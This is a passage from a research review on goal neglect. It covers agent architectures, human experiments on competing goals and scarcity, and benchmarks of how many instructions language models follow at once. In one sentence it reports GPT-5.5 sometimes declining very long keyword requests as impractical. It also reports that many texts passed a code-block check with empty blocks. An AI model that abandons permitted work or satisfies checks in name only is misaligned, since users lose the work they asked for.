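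Norman and Long also let events change an alarm. A goal's alarm rises temporarily when the agent can achieve the goal with a single action, or when something threatens the goal. This can lift even a minor goal over the threshold. Plans for other goals can also bring an alarm forward. For example, an agent about to cross a desert evaluates its thirst alarm as if it were already later, because it won't be able to look for water on the way.

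This depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent underestimates how long a job will take, the alarm peaks too late, and the goal can fail even though the planner eventually devotes all its computation to it.

### Checking resources before adopting a goal

An agent can also prevent neglect by not taking on too much. In 2002, Thangarajah and colleagues proposed that an agent should work out which resources a goal will necessarily need and which it might need, depending on the plan the agent chooses. Suppose the assistant can check the backups quickly in three minutes or thoroughly in five, so the goal necessarily needs three minutes and might need five. With six minutes of mail, the total is between nine and eleven minutes. The assistant has ten, so it can adopt both goals if it chooses the quick check. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and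 Bordini, 2008) describes an alternative that doesn't need these summaries of what each goal requires, because it represents the goals and plans as a Petri net, a kind of diagram for modelling processes that run side by side.

After an agent detects an overload, it must still choose which goals to keep. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that doesn't have enough energy to both pick up its own trash and help another robot. It compares how much it values each goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the one it values more.

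With more goals, the method based on pairwise clashes can drop a valuable goal and keep a much less valuable one. In one of their examples, eight goals have worths from 0.9 down to 0.2, and the method keeps those worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. It drops the second most valuable goal, worth 0.8, because that goal clashes with the one worth 0.9. It keeps the goal worth 0.2 because that goal clashes only with the one worth 0.8, which has been dropped.

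Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues offer two further algorithms, intended for cases where the agent has enough resources for some of the competing goals but not all. The first, for goals that compete over only one resource each, keeps just the most valuable goal in every overloaded set. The assistant is short only of time, so this algorithm would keep the mail and drop the other two duties. The backups would fit in the remaining four minutes, so dropping them repeats the fault the algorithms were supposed to fix. The second algorithm, for goals that compete over several resources, checks whether enough is left for the next most valuable goal. If the assistant used this one instead, it would keep the mail and the backups and drop only the calendar.

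Repeating the check can starve a goal, as with the assistant's suspended duty, because the result doesn't depend on how often the agent has already rejected the goal. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues mention a design by Khan and Lespérance in which rejected goals become inactive instead of disappearing, and may become active again when the world changes. This helps only if the world changes in the goal's favour.

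An agent's initial check that it has enough resources can also go out of date. Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that an agent often has enough resources for the goals people give it, but then runs into unexpected problems and forms new goals that need more. Their agent therefore estimates resource needs and uses priorities to select and monitor its goals.

### Paying for attention

OpenCog, an open-source project in general AI that Ben Goertzel helped found, treats attention as a currency. Each item in memory holds some "short-term importance", and the total supply is limited. The system charges an item rent while it is in the focus of attention and pays it wages when it proves useful. The system can also promise some of a goal's currency to procedures that are likely to achieve that goal, which makes those procedures more likely to run. A second currency, "long-term importance",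 affects which items stay in memory.

A goal in such an economy can run out of currency if it starts with little, or if its benefits take too long to arrive and it earns no wages in the meantime. A designer can prevent this by giving the goal a regular income, which works much like a reserved share of processing time.

Helgi Helgason, at Reykjavik University, designed an attention mechanism intended for many kinds of general AI system. It uses the system's current goals to produce patterns that describe relevant information, and gives priority to incoming data that match them. A separate process gives priority to anything new or unexpected, even if it matches no pattern. The mechanism also learns which of the system's own processes have been useful in similar situations. The system could still neglect a goal if the information the goal depends on changes too gradually to be surprising and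 matches none of the patterns.

### Simulated agents with limited capacity

In the designs so far, goals compete mainly for processing time. Goals can also compete for the detail with which an agent represents its situation. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues show this with a very simple world in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*. The agent starts in the middle of a nine-cell grid. A reward appears in one of two possible cells, and a signal indicates which. With enough capacity, the agent can always go straight to the reward, so the two goals of reaching it in one cell or the other are compatible. Turner and colleagues deliberately leave out tasks that are impossible at any capacity.

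They measure capacity in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. If the reward is directly above or directly below the agent, one bit tells it which way to go. With no capacity at all, it has to behave the same way in both cases. For each capacity $R$, they calculate the smallest possible error:

$$D(R)=\min_{\phi:\,I_\phi\le R}\ E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\big].$$

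Here $\phi$ is a way of grouping situations, and $I_\phi$ is the number of bits about the original situation that it keeps. The ideal policy is $\pi^*$, the policy of an agent that uses the grouping is $\pi_\phi$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\phi$ departs from $\pi^*$. The calculation gives the best any agent with that capacity could do. The agent doesn't learn in this model.

At low capacity, the agent's behaviour depends on the two goals. If they are equally easy and equally frequent, the agent hedges, for example by going up half the time and down half the time. If one reward is closer, the agent tends to specialise in it, especially if it is also more frequent. When the rewards are in opposite corners, the agent moves almost at random.

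Adding capacity always reduced the error, as one would expect if the goals compete. But the agent sometimes did worse on the simpler task. When the rewards were on opposite edges, one bit was nearly enough for perfect behaviour, yet with very little capacity the agent did worse than on a more complex task with rewards in adjacent corners. Adjacent corners lie partly in the same direction, so a move towards one is often a move towards the other.

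The hedging result depends partly on how Turner and colleagues measure error. Suppose the reward is above the agent 70 percent of the time and below it 30 percent of the time, and the agent has no capacity to tell which. The measure gives an infinite penalty to an agent that never goes down, because that is sometimes the ideal move. Its best policy is therefore to go up 70 percent of the time, which makes the first move right in

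$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$$

of cases. An agent that always went up would be right in 70 percent of cases. So an agent that simply maximised its chance of a correct first move would neglect the less frequent goal completely.

Turner and colleagues prove that a small error $D(R)$ means a small loss of reward, at most $\sqrt{D(R)}/\big(\sqrt2\,(1-\gamma)^2\big)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. But if $\gamma$ is 0.9, this limit exceeds the total reward available once the error is above 0.02, so it no longer guarantees anything. The model also treats capacity as a fixed ceiling, so the agent can't move capacity from one goal to another as needed.

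*An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2006) analyses decision-making systems mathematically and finds that, under natural physiological limits, the best system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" parts that conflict with one another. Evolution could therefore produce internal conflict even if it selected only for the success of the whole animal. A particular agent's internal conflicts may still not be useful, since the result shows only that the best system can have them.

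Competing parts can also help an agent learn. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues trained simulated agents to keep several bodily variables, comparable to hunger and thirst, close to their ideal levels. One design used a single learner with one overall measure of success. The other used a separate learner for each need and combined their preferences to choose an action. The agents with separate learners explored more without being instructed to, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs increased.

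This suggests that giving each goal its own learner can protect it from neglect, because that learner keeps tracking the goal whatever the others are doing. But every learner evaluated every action, so none had to wait for processing time. An agent that could run only a few of its learners at each step would again have to choose which ones to leave out.

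## Experiments on people with several goals

Researchers who study people have to work out which resource is scarce, whereas the designers of the simulated agents set the limit themselves. Sometimes the scarce resource is time, but a person with plenty of time can still leave out part of a task.

### Goal neglect

*Goal neglect* is the failure to carry out a requirement that a person understands and can state. Bhandari and Duncan (2014) explain in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* that researchers have found it both in patients with frontal lobe brain damage and in healthy people. In a 1996 study by John Duncan and colleagues, some people got an entire task wrong and then recalled its rules correctly. Neglect is most common in people with low scores on tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

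In 2008, Duncan and colleagues showed people pairs of digits with a coloured shape around each digit. If the two shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, people had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. One group learned only these rules. Another group also learned and practised a rule to add the digits together if they had no shapes around them. The experimenters then told this group that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to break one of the other rules. A common mistake was to press a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

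This is hard to explain if goals compete only for time, because the unused rule took no time during the task. Duncan and colleagues also found that making one part of a task more demanding while people were doing it did not make them neglect another part. They proposed that people assemble their instructions into a *task model*, a kind of working memory with limited room, and that the rules compete for a place in it.

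Bhandari and Duncan tested whether the total number of rules was what mattered. Their 32 participants, aged 40 to 67, each did four tasks, and each task mixed two sub-tasks in random order. In one sub-task, the person saw a motorbike with two letters beneath it and had to touch the lower-case letter. If there was a dot below that letter, as there was on a quarter of the trials, they had to touch the dot instead. A more complex version showed four pictures and added two rules for finding the right one. A plus or minus sign indicated which half of the screen to use, and on that half the person had to choose the motorbike and ignore a car. Everyone had to repeat all the rules correctly before starting, and then had up to 20 seconds for each response.

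The two extra rules made people worse at handling the exception in the same sub-task. Extra rules in the other sub-task had no detectable effect, so the total number of rules was not the cause. Each person did eight sub-tasks, and in 30 of the 256 sub-tasks the person got at least half of the exceptions wrong. Forgetting could explain only 9 of these 30 cases, because in the other 21 the person's later description of the rules did not account for the errors.

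Making trials easier did not help much either. In some blocks, half of the trials in the complex sub-tasks showed only one picture, so people did not need the extra rules. They handled the exception correctly on 84.0 percent of these trials and 81.4 percent of the full trials, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bhandari and Duncan conclude that neglect depends on how easily a person can separate the rules for the current decision from the rest. This may explain the 2008 result, because the unused rule there concerned the same kind of digits as the others, whereas Bhandari and Duncan's sub-tasks used mostly different pictures. They also found that neglect developed over the first few trials and then stabilised, so it seems to arise when people first try to turn their instructions into actions.

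The participants were older than average because the experiment needed enough people with low intelligence test scores. Those who scored above 100 rarely fell below 50 percent accuracy. A rule about a dot is also only a small part of a task, and people may treat it differently from a separate goal they can choose to spend time on.

Bhandari and Duncan connect their explanation with early research on artificial intelligence. A program that plans by searching through possible actions has more to search as the problem grows, so it helps to divide the problem into parts and consider only a few alternatives at a time. By analogy, the assistant might update its calendar more reliably if it saw only the calendar's rules while doing so. Experiments on language models are the way to find out whether models given many instructions behave like people in this respect.

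### Two goals with deadlines

Other experiments do make goals compete for time. Schmidt and DeShon (2007) asked people to draw up class schedules for students at two fictitious colleges. Each college had a queue of students, which new students joined unpredictably, and people tried to clear both queues by a deadline. They could work on only one schedule at a time. They generally worked on the longer queue at first, but shifted to the shorter one as the deadline approached.

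Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, built a model that reproduces this switch. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal (2018), in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, describe how it works. At each point the person picks the goal with the higher expected utility $U_k$, which is the value of working on the goal now multiplied by the chance of achieving it:

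$$U_k=\kappa_k d_k\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(TA_k-TR_k)}}.$$

The distance to the goal is $d_k$, here the number of students still waiting, and $\kappa_k$ is the goal's importance. $TA_k$ is the time available and $TR_k$ the time the person thinks the goal will take. The constant $\gamma$ determines how strongly the difference between them affects the person's confidence. If the two times are equal, the person expects a 50 percent chance of success. (This form of the second factor comes from a later version of the model.)

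Suppose college A has ten students waiting and college B has four, each schedule takes a minute, the colleges are equally important, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If new arrivals keep the queues at these lengths, the model gives the following choices.

| Minutes left | Chance of finishing A | Utility of A | Chance of finishing B | Utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 9.9 | 100% | 4.0 | A |
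| 12 | 73% | 7.3 | 98% | 3.9 | A |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 | 62% | 2.5 | B |

The switch comes with about nine minutes left. Until then, people give a goal higher priority when it falls behind, so a neglected goal tends to recover, much as a waiting job does when a system raises its priority. After the switch, they give a goal lower priority when it is behind, and they give up on the college that has waited longest. This can be sensible if a half-cleared queue is worth nothing. Schmidt and Dolis (2009) found that the switch depended on people's expectations. People often favoured the goal they were further from reaching when they thought they could achieve both, and the one they were closer to reaching when they thought they could not.

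The model has the same weakness as an agent that checks its goals one at a time. Its formula compares the time each goal needs with all the remaining time, as if the other goal needed none. With 12 minutes left, the model gives A a 73 percent chance and B a 98 percent chance, although the two queues together need 14 minutes.

In ordinary life, goals rarely share a deadline. The original model implies that people will favour the goal with the later deadline, other things being equal, because they have a better chance of achieving it. Ballard and colleagues tested this in four experiments in which people pursued two goals with different deadlines. People generally favoured the goal with the earlier deadline. Of the four versions of the model they compared, the best replaced distance with time pressure and discounted rewards further in the future.

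Favouring the earlier deadline is not necessarily a mistake. Dean and Boddy's procedure, which finds the best division of computing time when returns diminish, also works on the goals in order of their deadlines. A goal with no deadline is at greater risk of neglect. If urgency comes from time pressure, people may keep postponing a goal like writing a book while they attend to a series of more urgent ones.

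Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) measured how far people's choices fall short of the best possible ones, which they calculated using dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the last decision. They used a theory of how people treat gains and losses to predict how people would depart from the best choices, including by being too cautious when pursuing something desirable. People's priorities also depend on whether the goal is to reach a good outcome or avoid a bad one.

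Some of the shortfall may come from how hard the calculation is. Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, point out that detailed planning can take too much computation when a goal is still far off. They study how people combine it with simpler rules. *The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals* (2018) represents goals and the means of achieving them as a network, and predicts how well people do from the difficulty of choosing the best set of means. On this theory, people can fail even when they have the skill and motivation to succeed. Alister, Ballard and Herbert, in *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, note that people seem to set priorities fairly rationally when they have time to think, but that what they do when time is short is less clear.

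Most of these experiments involve two goals in a single session, so they provide little evidence about a goal that somebody neglects for months. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) is an exception, as it includes a diary study of people on diets. It proposes that people step up their effort, coast, give up or switch goals depending on how they feel about their progress and how close they are to success.

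### Does scarcity itself cause neglect?

People with less time or money have to leave more undone. In 2012, Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argued that scarcity also changes how people think, by drawing their attention to the most pressing need and away from everything else. Someone worried about this week's bills might therefore take out an expensive loan without thinking enough about the cost of repaying it.

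In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, 68 people played a video game in which they fired blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had three shots per level, or 30 in total, and "rich" players had 15 per level, or 150 in total. Some players could borrow extra shots, but each one took two shots from their total budget. Poor players took longer to aim, scored more points per shot and borrowed a much larger share of their budget. Borrowing left the poor players worse off, while the rich players did about equally well with or without it. The researchers took the careful aiming as a sign of focus and the borrowing as a sign of neglect.

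In 2018 another team failed to replicate the first experiment in the paper, in which people took an attention test after playing a word game. Shah and colleagues then repeated all five of their experiments online, with roughly 900 to 1,450 people in each. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir's *An exercise in self-replication* (2019) reports that nine of the 13 original analyses replicated, two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two failed.

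| Measure | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot without borrowing, poor and rich | 2.31 and 1.67 | 2.42 and 1.91 |
| Share of budget borrowed, poor and rich | 24% and 2% | 20% and 3% |
| Correlation between poor players' aiming time and later borrowing | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Score on the attention test after the word game, poor and rich | 45.1 and 52.9 | 44.1 and 42.0 |

The main differences between rich and poor players were therefore real. But the correlation in the third row disappeared in the larger sample, and it was the most direct evidence that focusing on one need caused people to neglect another.

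tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, argue that the structure of the game explains even the results that replicated. Each level had seven targets, so the first shots were the most valuable. Players in the original experiment scored an average of 2.81 points with their first shot on a level and 1.80 with their third, and rich players scored only 0.69 with their fifteenth. Poor players who could not borrow had a higher average because they never got to take the later shots. On the first three shots of each level, they scored no better than rich players, even though they had taken longer to aim.

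The levels never ran out, so players could get the most from each shot by firing once per level and moving on. Neither the poor nor the rich players did this. Among those who could not borrow, the poor fired about 2.5 shots per level and the rich about 5.7. At 2.81 points a shot, the poor players could have earned about 84 points with their budget, but they got about 69. The rich players could have earned about 420 but got about 250. By this measure, the rich players wasted a larger share of their shots, although some may have preferred to finish the game sooner.

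The borrowing has a similar explanation. Poor players could borrow on 45 percent of levels, and rich players on only 2 percent. When they could borrow, poor players did so 69 percent of the time and rich players every time. Few rich players ever faced this choice, so tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new experiment with 174 people that gave both groups the same opportunities. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure some of their points against a drought. Eight of the offers were worth buying and two were not. Poor players bought an average of 4.7 of the good offers and rich players 4.9, and poor players were less likely to buy the bad ones.

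The new experiment had fewer participants than planned, and the researchers departed from their preregistered analysis. A defender of the theory might also say that buying insurance is part of managing a scarce resource, so scarcity would draw attention towards it. But tho Pesch and colleagues object that the theory does not specify which decisions should get more attention and which less, so its supporters can attribute any good decision to focus and any bad one to neglect.

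Researchers also disagree about a study in which people ordered a meal from a menu while a device tracked their eyes. Tomm and Zhao's *Scarcity captures attention and induces neglect* (2016) reports that people with a small budget looked longer at the prices and neglected a useful discount. According to tho Pesch and colleagues, these people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the discount, but they were no less likely to ask for it or to report having seen it. A small budget also changes the task, because people with little to spend have to add up the prices, so they may look at the menu differently without having a different mindset.

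Many other findings on scarcity have also failed to replicate. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021) repeated 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 article, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Only four gave statistically significant results. Three of those four asked people to think about a financial constraint and then make a financial or consumer decision. The audit covered only studies that could run online, so it did not test field studies of poor people.

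In their 2022 *Correction for O'Donnell et al.*, the auditors withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had not been significant. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao objected to the audit in a letter titled *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). In a separate review, *The Psychology of Poverty* (2023), Haushofer and Salicath judged the evidence on how scarcity and stress affect decisions to be relatively weak. For now, it is safer to explain neglect under scarcity by the choices people face than by a special effect of scarcity on their attention.

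### The case for persistence

People often keep working on a goal after a better one becomes available. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, but *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that it can be a good general strategy. In one experiment the paper describes, both adults and children tended to keep a chosen goal after learning what it would require, even though they had not yet invested anything in it.

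One reason to persist is that switching takes effort, because a person has to put one set of steps out of mind and recall another. The software assistant's mail and backups take nine of its ten minutes, so if each switch between them takes half a minute, it has time for only two. If it switched after every minute of work, it would spend a third of its time switching. If it worked for five minutes at a stretch, it would lose only 9 percent, but each duty would have to wait six minutes for its next turn instead of two.

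Persistence also saves the effort of reconsidering, which is why Bratman and colleagues wanted agents to commit to their plans. Prystawski and colleagues (2020) ask why people have goals at all, since an agent in classical decision theory could choose the best action each time. They look for the answer in the limits on human planning and attention. Holton and colleagues add that commitment protects a plan from passing temptations. Somebody who decides in the morning to make lasagne may be less likely to notice a takeaway on the way home. Choosing a goal can also create motivation, as when a child becomes absorbed in building a tower and then knocks it down.

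This comes at the expense of other goals. In a study by Holton and others, the people most committed to their goal were also the worst at reporting information about the alternatives. As they progressed, participants increasingly ignored improvements in the other goals but still noticed when their own goal lost value. Monitoring only the current goal takes little computation. It works well when that goal fails, but if it keeps going well, a neglected goal can become much more valuable without prompting a switch. Bratman and colleagues' filter had an override for such cases.

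How persistent a person should be depends on the environment. Holton and colleagues suggest that people should commit more when they have many alternatives, when information is hard to get, or when temptations are common. Pollack's simulated agents partly fit this, since commitment helped them most when their world changed at a moderate rate. It is not yet clear how well people adjust their commitment to such conditions.

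Holton and colleagues compare human goals with *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a method in which an artificial agent breaks a task into reusable routines. Each routine has conditions for starting, a way of acting and conditions for stopping, so choosing a goal resembles choosing a routine. The routines are often fixed once the agent has learned them, whereas people tend to keep the goal and change the means. If the usual shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another shop before considering a different recipe. Holton and colleagues leave open how to build artificial agents that keep a goal while changing the means, and how people switch between several active goals when their surroundings keep changing.

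## Experiments on language models given many tasks at once

A prompt to a language model can contain any number of requests, and a program can often check which of them the answer meets.

### Hundreds of keywords in one report

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports containing required words, such as "accountability". The lists of required words in this test, called IFScale, ran from 10 to 500 words, and a program checked whether each exact word appeared. The requirements were compatible, since a long enough report could contain all the words.

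No model included every required word when given 500. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, including 68 percent. OpenAI's o3 included 62.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 42.9 percent and DeepSeek-R1 30.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words, after which their accuracy declined. GPT-4.1's accuracy declined steadily, while Llama 4 Scout lost most of its accuracy early and then levelled off.

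Most errors were omissions, though a model could also fail by altering a word, such as writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". When asked to include 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 for every one it altered.

Including the keywords could also compete with writing a coherent report. When asked to include 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 *tokens* (pieces of text about as long as a short word), so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. Its reports became less coherent, while most other models' reports stayed coherent. A longer report would have left o3 room for both goals.

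Newer models do far better. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It first retested three of the 2025 models and got scores within about 10 points of the originals. The newer models then reached 100 percent with 500 words, so Arize drew up a vocabulary of 10,000.

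DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out words when the list reached about 750 words, and it left out nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent at 5,000, though it dipped once, at 4,000. With very long lists, it sometimes stopped partway and replied that the request was impractical.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. The reasoning was meant to help it write the report but left too few tokens for the writing, much as the software assistant can fail to carry out a duty because it spends too long deciding what to do.

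Arize ran fairly few trials (92 calls to GPT-5.5, including test runs), and an instruction to include a particular word is unusually simple. But the rise from 68 percent in 2025 to 100 percent in 2026 is too large to be noise, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

### Competition and accumulated errors

With 5,000 keywords, a score of 99 percent means about 50 words are missing. That may be fine in a business report, but not if every word has to appear. Suppose the assistant meets each of eight rules 90 percent of the time, independently of the others and however many rules it has. It will meet all eight only $0.9^8$, or 43 percent, of the time, because separate errors accumulate even when the rules don't compete.

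Under competition, each rule's own pass rate falls as the list gets longer. If it fell to 80 percent with eight rules, the assistant would meet all eight 17 percent of the time. Competition and accumulation therefore both predict that a model will rarely meet every rule on a long list, but only competition predicts that the average share of rules met will fall. IFScale measures this average, so accumulation can't explain its results.

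### Up to twelve rules for one essay

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, in which 15 models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. An essay on renewable energy, for example, might need exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checked every rule, and Vasileva measured both the average share of rules followed and the share of texts that followed all of them.

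Vasileva removed combinations that no text could satisfy. Some contain two contradictory rules, such as a ban on digits and a requirement to include numbers written as digits. Others contain three rules that can't all be met, such as exactly 50 words, six sentences, and at least ten words per sentence. A text can follow any two of these, but following all three is impossible because six such sentences need at least 60 words. As with the assistant's three duties, checking the rules in pairs would miss the problem. Unlike the duties, these rules conflict, because the 50-word limit is itself a rule and extra computing can't raise it.

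The filter rejected about 32 percent of random combinations of four rules, 61 percent of those with six, 82 percent with eight and 98 percent with twelve. Compatible combinations of rules like these become rare as the list grows, so an agent that keeps accepting requirements without checking them will probably end up with goals that conflict.

Some of the rule sets tested may have been impossible to satisfy. One rule requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the sentence before, and another forbids using any word twice. Vasileva uses this pair elsewhere as an example of a contradiction, but it is not on the paper's list of blocked pairs. A random set of twelve rules has about a 10 percent chance of containing both.

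The table gives the average share of rules that some of the models followed. The last column gives the smallest number of rules at which a model followed all of them in fewer than half of its texts.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Fewer than half fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 rules |
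| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 rules |
| Average of all 15 | 71% | 56% | 41% | 29% | – |

Across all the models, the average pass rate with $k$ rules is close to

$$72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added rule lowers it by about 8 percent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points. With eight rules, the models met 40.7 percent of the rules on average but met all eight in only 5.7 percent of texts.

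Longer lists reduced compliance with some rules much more than others. Models obeyed a ban on one particular word 98 percent of the time when it was the only rule and 90 percent overall. For the rule linking each sentence to the one before, the figures were 86 and 30 percent. Vasileva finds that compliance falls most for rules a model has to track throughout the text. This is consistent with competition for processing, but such rules are also easier to break while following other rules. For instance, a model can miss an exact word count whenever it changes a sentence to satisfy another rule.

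This difference helps explain how GPT-5.5 could include almost all of 5,000 keywords yet fail on most texts with seven rules. A keyword only has to appear once, and a model that misses 50 of 5,000 still scores 99 percent. There is therefore no single answer, even for one model, to the question in the title of Jaroslawicz and colleagues' paper, "How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?"

The program can also count a rule as met when the model has done almost nothing to follow it. Among the texts that passed a rule requiring blocks of program code, 82 percent had empty blocks.

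### Is the fall due to competition?

Accumulation alone would have kept the average pass rate near 72 percent. Vasileva checked that the longer lists did not contain harder rules, so the fall to 41 percent results from having more rules. Competition for processing may not be the only cause. Rules can also make each other harder to follow, as when a banned letter leaves fewer words for meeting the other rules.

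Vasileva nevertheless attributes the collapse to accumulation, because failures are nearly independent. For each of 601 pairs of rules, the study measures how strongly the two tend to fail in the same texts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation is 0.067, and more than half of the pairs are within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, of about 0.5, are between rules that depend on the same feature. If a text has the wrong number of sentences, every rule that requires a certain number fails.

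This is good evidence against interference between particular pairs. If one rule could pass only at another's expense, their failures would be negatively correlated, but only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. (Vasileva treats negative correlations as a sign that two rules are easier together. They are the opposite, because they make it less likely that both pass.)

The correlations are much weaker evidence against competition for something that all the rules share. If each rule in every eight-rule text got an eighth of the model's attention, and therefore passed 41 percent of the time instead of 72, failures could be completely independent even though competition caused the whole drop. Vasileva compares only texts with the same number of rules, so the correlations can't reveal a drop that is the same in all of those texts.

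Multiplying the averages doesn't settle the matter either. If rules kept their single-rule pass rate, a model would meet all eight in

$$0.72^8\approx7\%$$

of texts. The observed figure is 5.7 percent, which makes it look as if longer lists hardly matter. But starting from the pass rate with eight rules gives

$$0.407^8\approx0.1\%,$$

which makes it look as if rules succeed together far more often than chance would allow.

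Both calculations treat 15 very different models as one. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 met 80.2 percent of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1 percent. If failures were independent within each model, GPT-5.5 would meet all eight in 17 percent of its texts and DeepSeek almost never, for an average of about 8.6 percent. Averaging the two pass rates before raising them to the eighth power gives 0.2 percent, so combining just these two models makes the estimate too low by a factor of about forty.

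Vasileva's own test of independence has a related problem. In the test, models meet all their rules more often than independence predicts, by 26 percentage points when there is only one rule. With one rule there are no pass rates to multiply together, so the gap should be zero. It seems to arise because the prediction uses each rule's pass rate averaged over lists of every length, and the longer lists lower that average.

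The share of the collapse due to accumulation varies by model. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met a single rule 98.4 percent of the time, so accumulation alone would let it meet all of seven rules in about 89 percent of texts. It met all seven in fewer than half, which means most of its collapse comes from the fall in each rule's pass rate. Llama 3.1 405B met a single rule only 62.4 percent of the time. Accumulation alone would reduce its complete successes to about 2 percent with eight rules, so a weak model can fail at long lists even without competition.

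In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on writing and coding tasks. They kept the underlying task the same while varying the number of instructions, up to ten for a piece of writing and six for a piece of code. Performance fell consistently as the number grew. A formula that used only this number predicted performance with an error of about 10 percent, even for new combinations of instructions. The number of instructions therefore seems to matter more than which ones a prompt combines, but both accumulation and general competition would produce that result.

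In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also asked ten models that process images to select things in a scene according to up to eight rules. Failures on this task had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.017 for text in the same version. A single factor, how accurately the model perceived the scene, explained most of the image failures. Models that perceived scenes accurately performed almost as well when given more rules.

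### Instructions that clash

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) found more interference between particular instructions. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 20 instructions at once, drawn from a set of 22, mostly on requests for advice. The models followed a single instruction about 96 percent of the time. When given 20, Sonnet followed 60 percent, Gemini 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent.

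The researchers deliberately did not screen the lists for compatibility, because real prompts don't get such a check. Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 cannot be followed together, such as writing the answer in JSON, a data format for programs, and starting it with "Answer:". Because of these pairs, even a perfect model could follow at most 16 instructions in more than half of the possible lists of 20. Conflict therefore explains some of the decline, but not nearly enough to account for a score of 20 percent.

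Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair on its own. About 12 percent of the possible pairs failed together more often than their separate pass rates would predict. Sonnet, for example, always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was the only instruction, and always added a section on its assumptions when that was the only one, but it never did both. (The confidence interval reported for the 12 percent runs from 4.6 to 11.6, so it doesn't contain the estimate itself.)

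These clashes don't explain which model declined most. GPT-5-mini did worst with 20 instructions, but it had the fewest pairs that clashed even though both instructions could be satisfied together: 23, compared with 26 for Sonnet and 34 for Gemini. The ranking also changed with the task. When writing code instead of advice, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet both followed about 44 percent of 20 instructions.

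Sonnet rewrote the lists by grouping related instructions, merging those that overlapped and noting which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the rewritten lists raised the score of GPT-5-mini, the weakest model, by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by 3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet's. Only reordering the instructions or making the list longer did little for the two weaker models. This resembles Bhandari and Duncan's finding that people neglect a rule less when they can easily separate it from the others. Even with the rewritten list, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of 20 instructions.

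When rules conflict, models tend to sacrifice the same ones. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with rules that could not all be satisfied. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models included the word in 73 to 100 percent of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7 percent. Adding up to six compatible rules did not change this preference. The rule against the letter almost always loses, like the assistant's calendar under a strict ranking.

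### More attempts, more planning and more room

If the rules compete for a resource, adding more of it should help. Vasileva tried several ways of doing this, each on three models.

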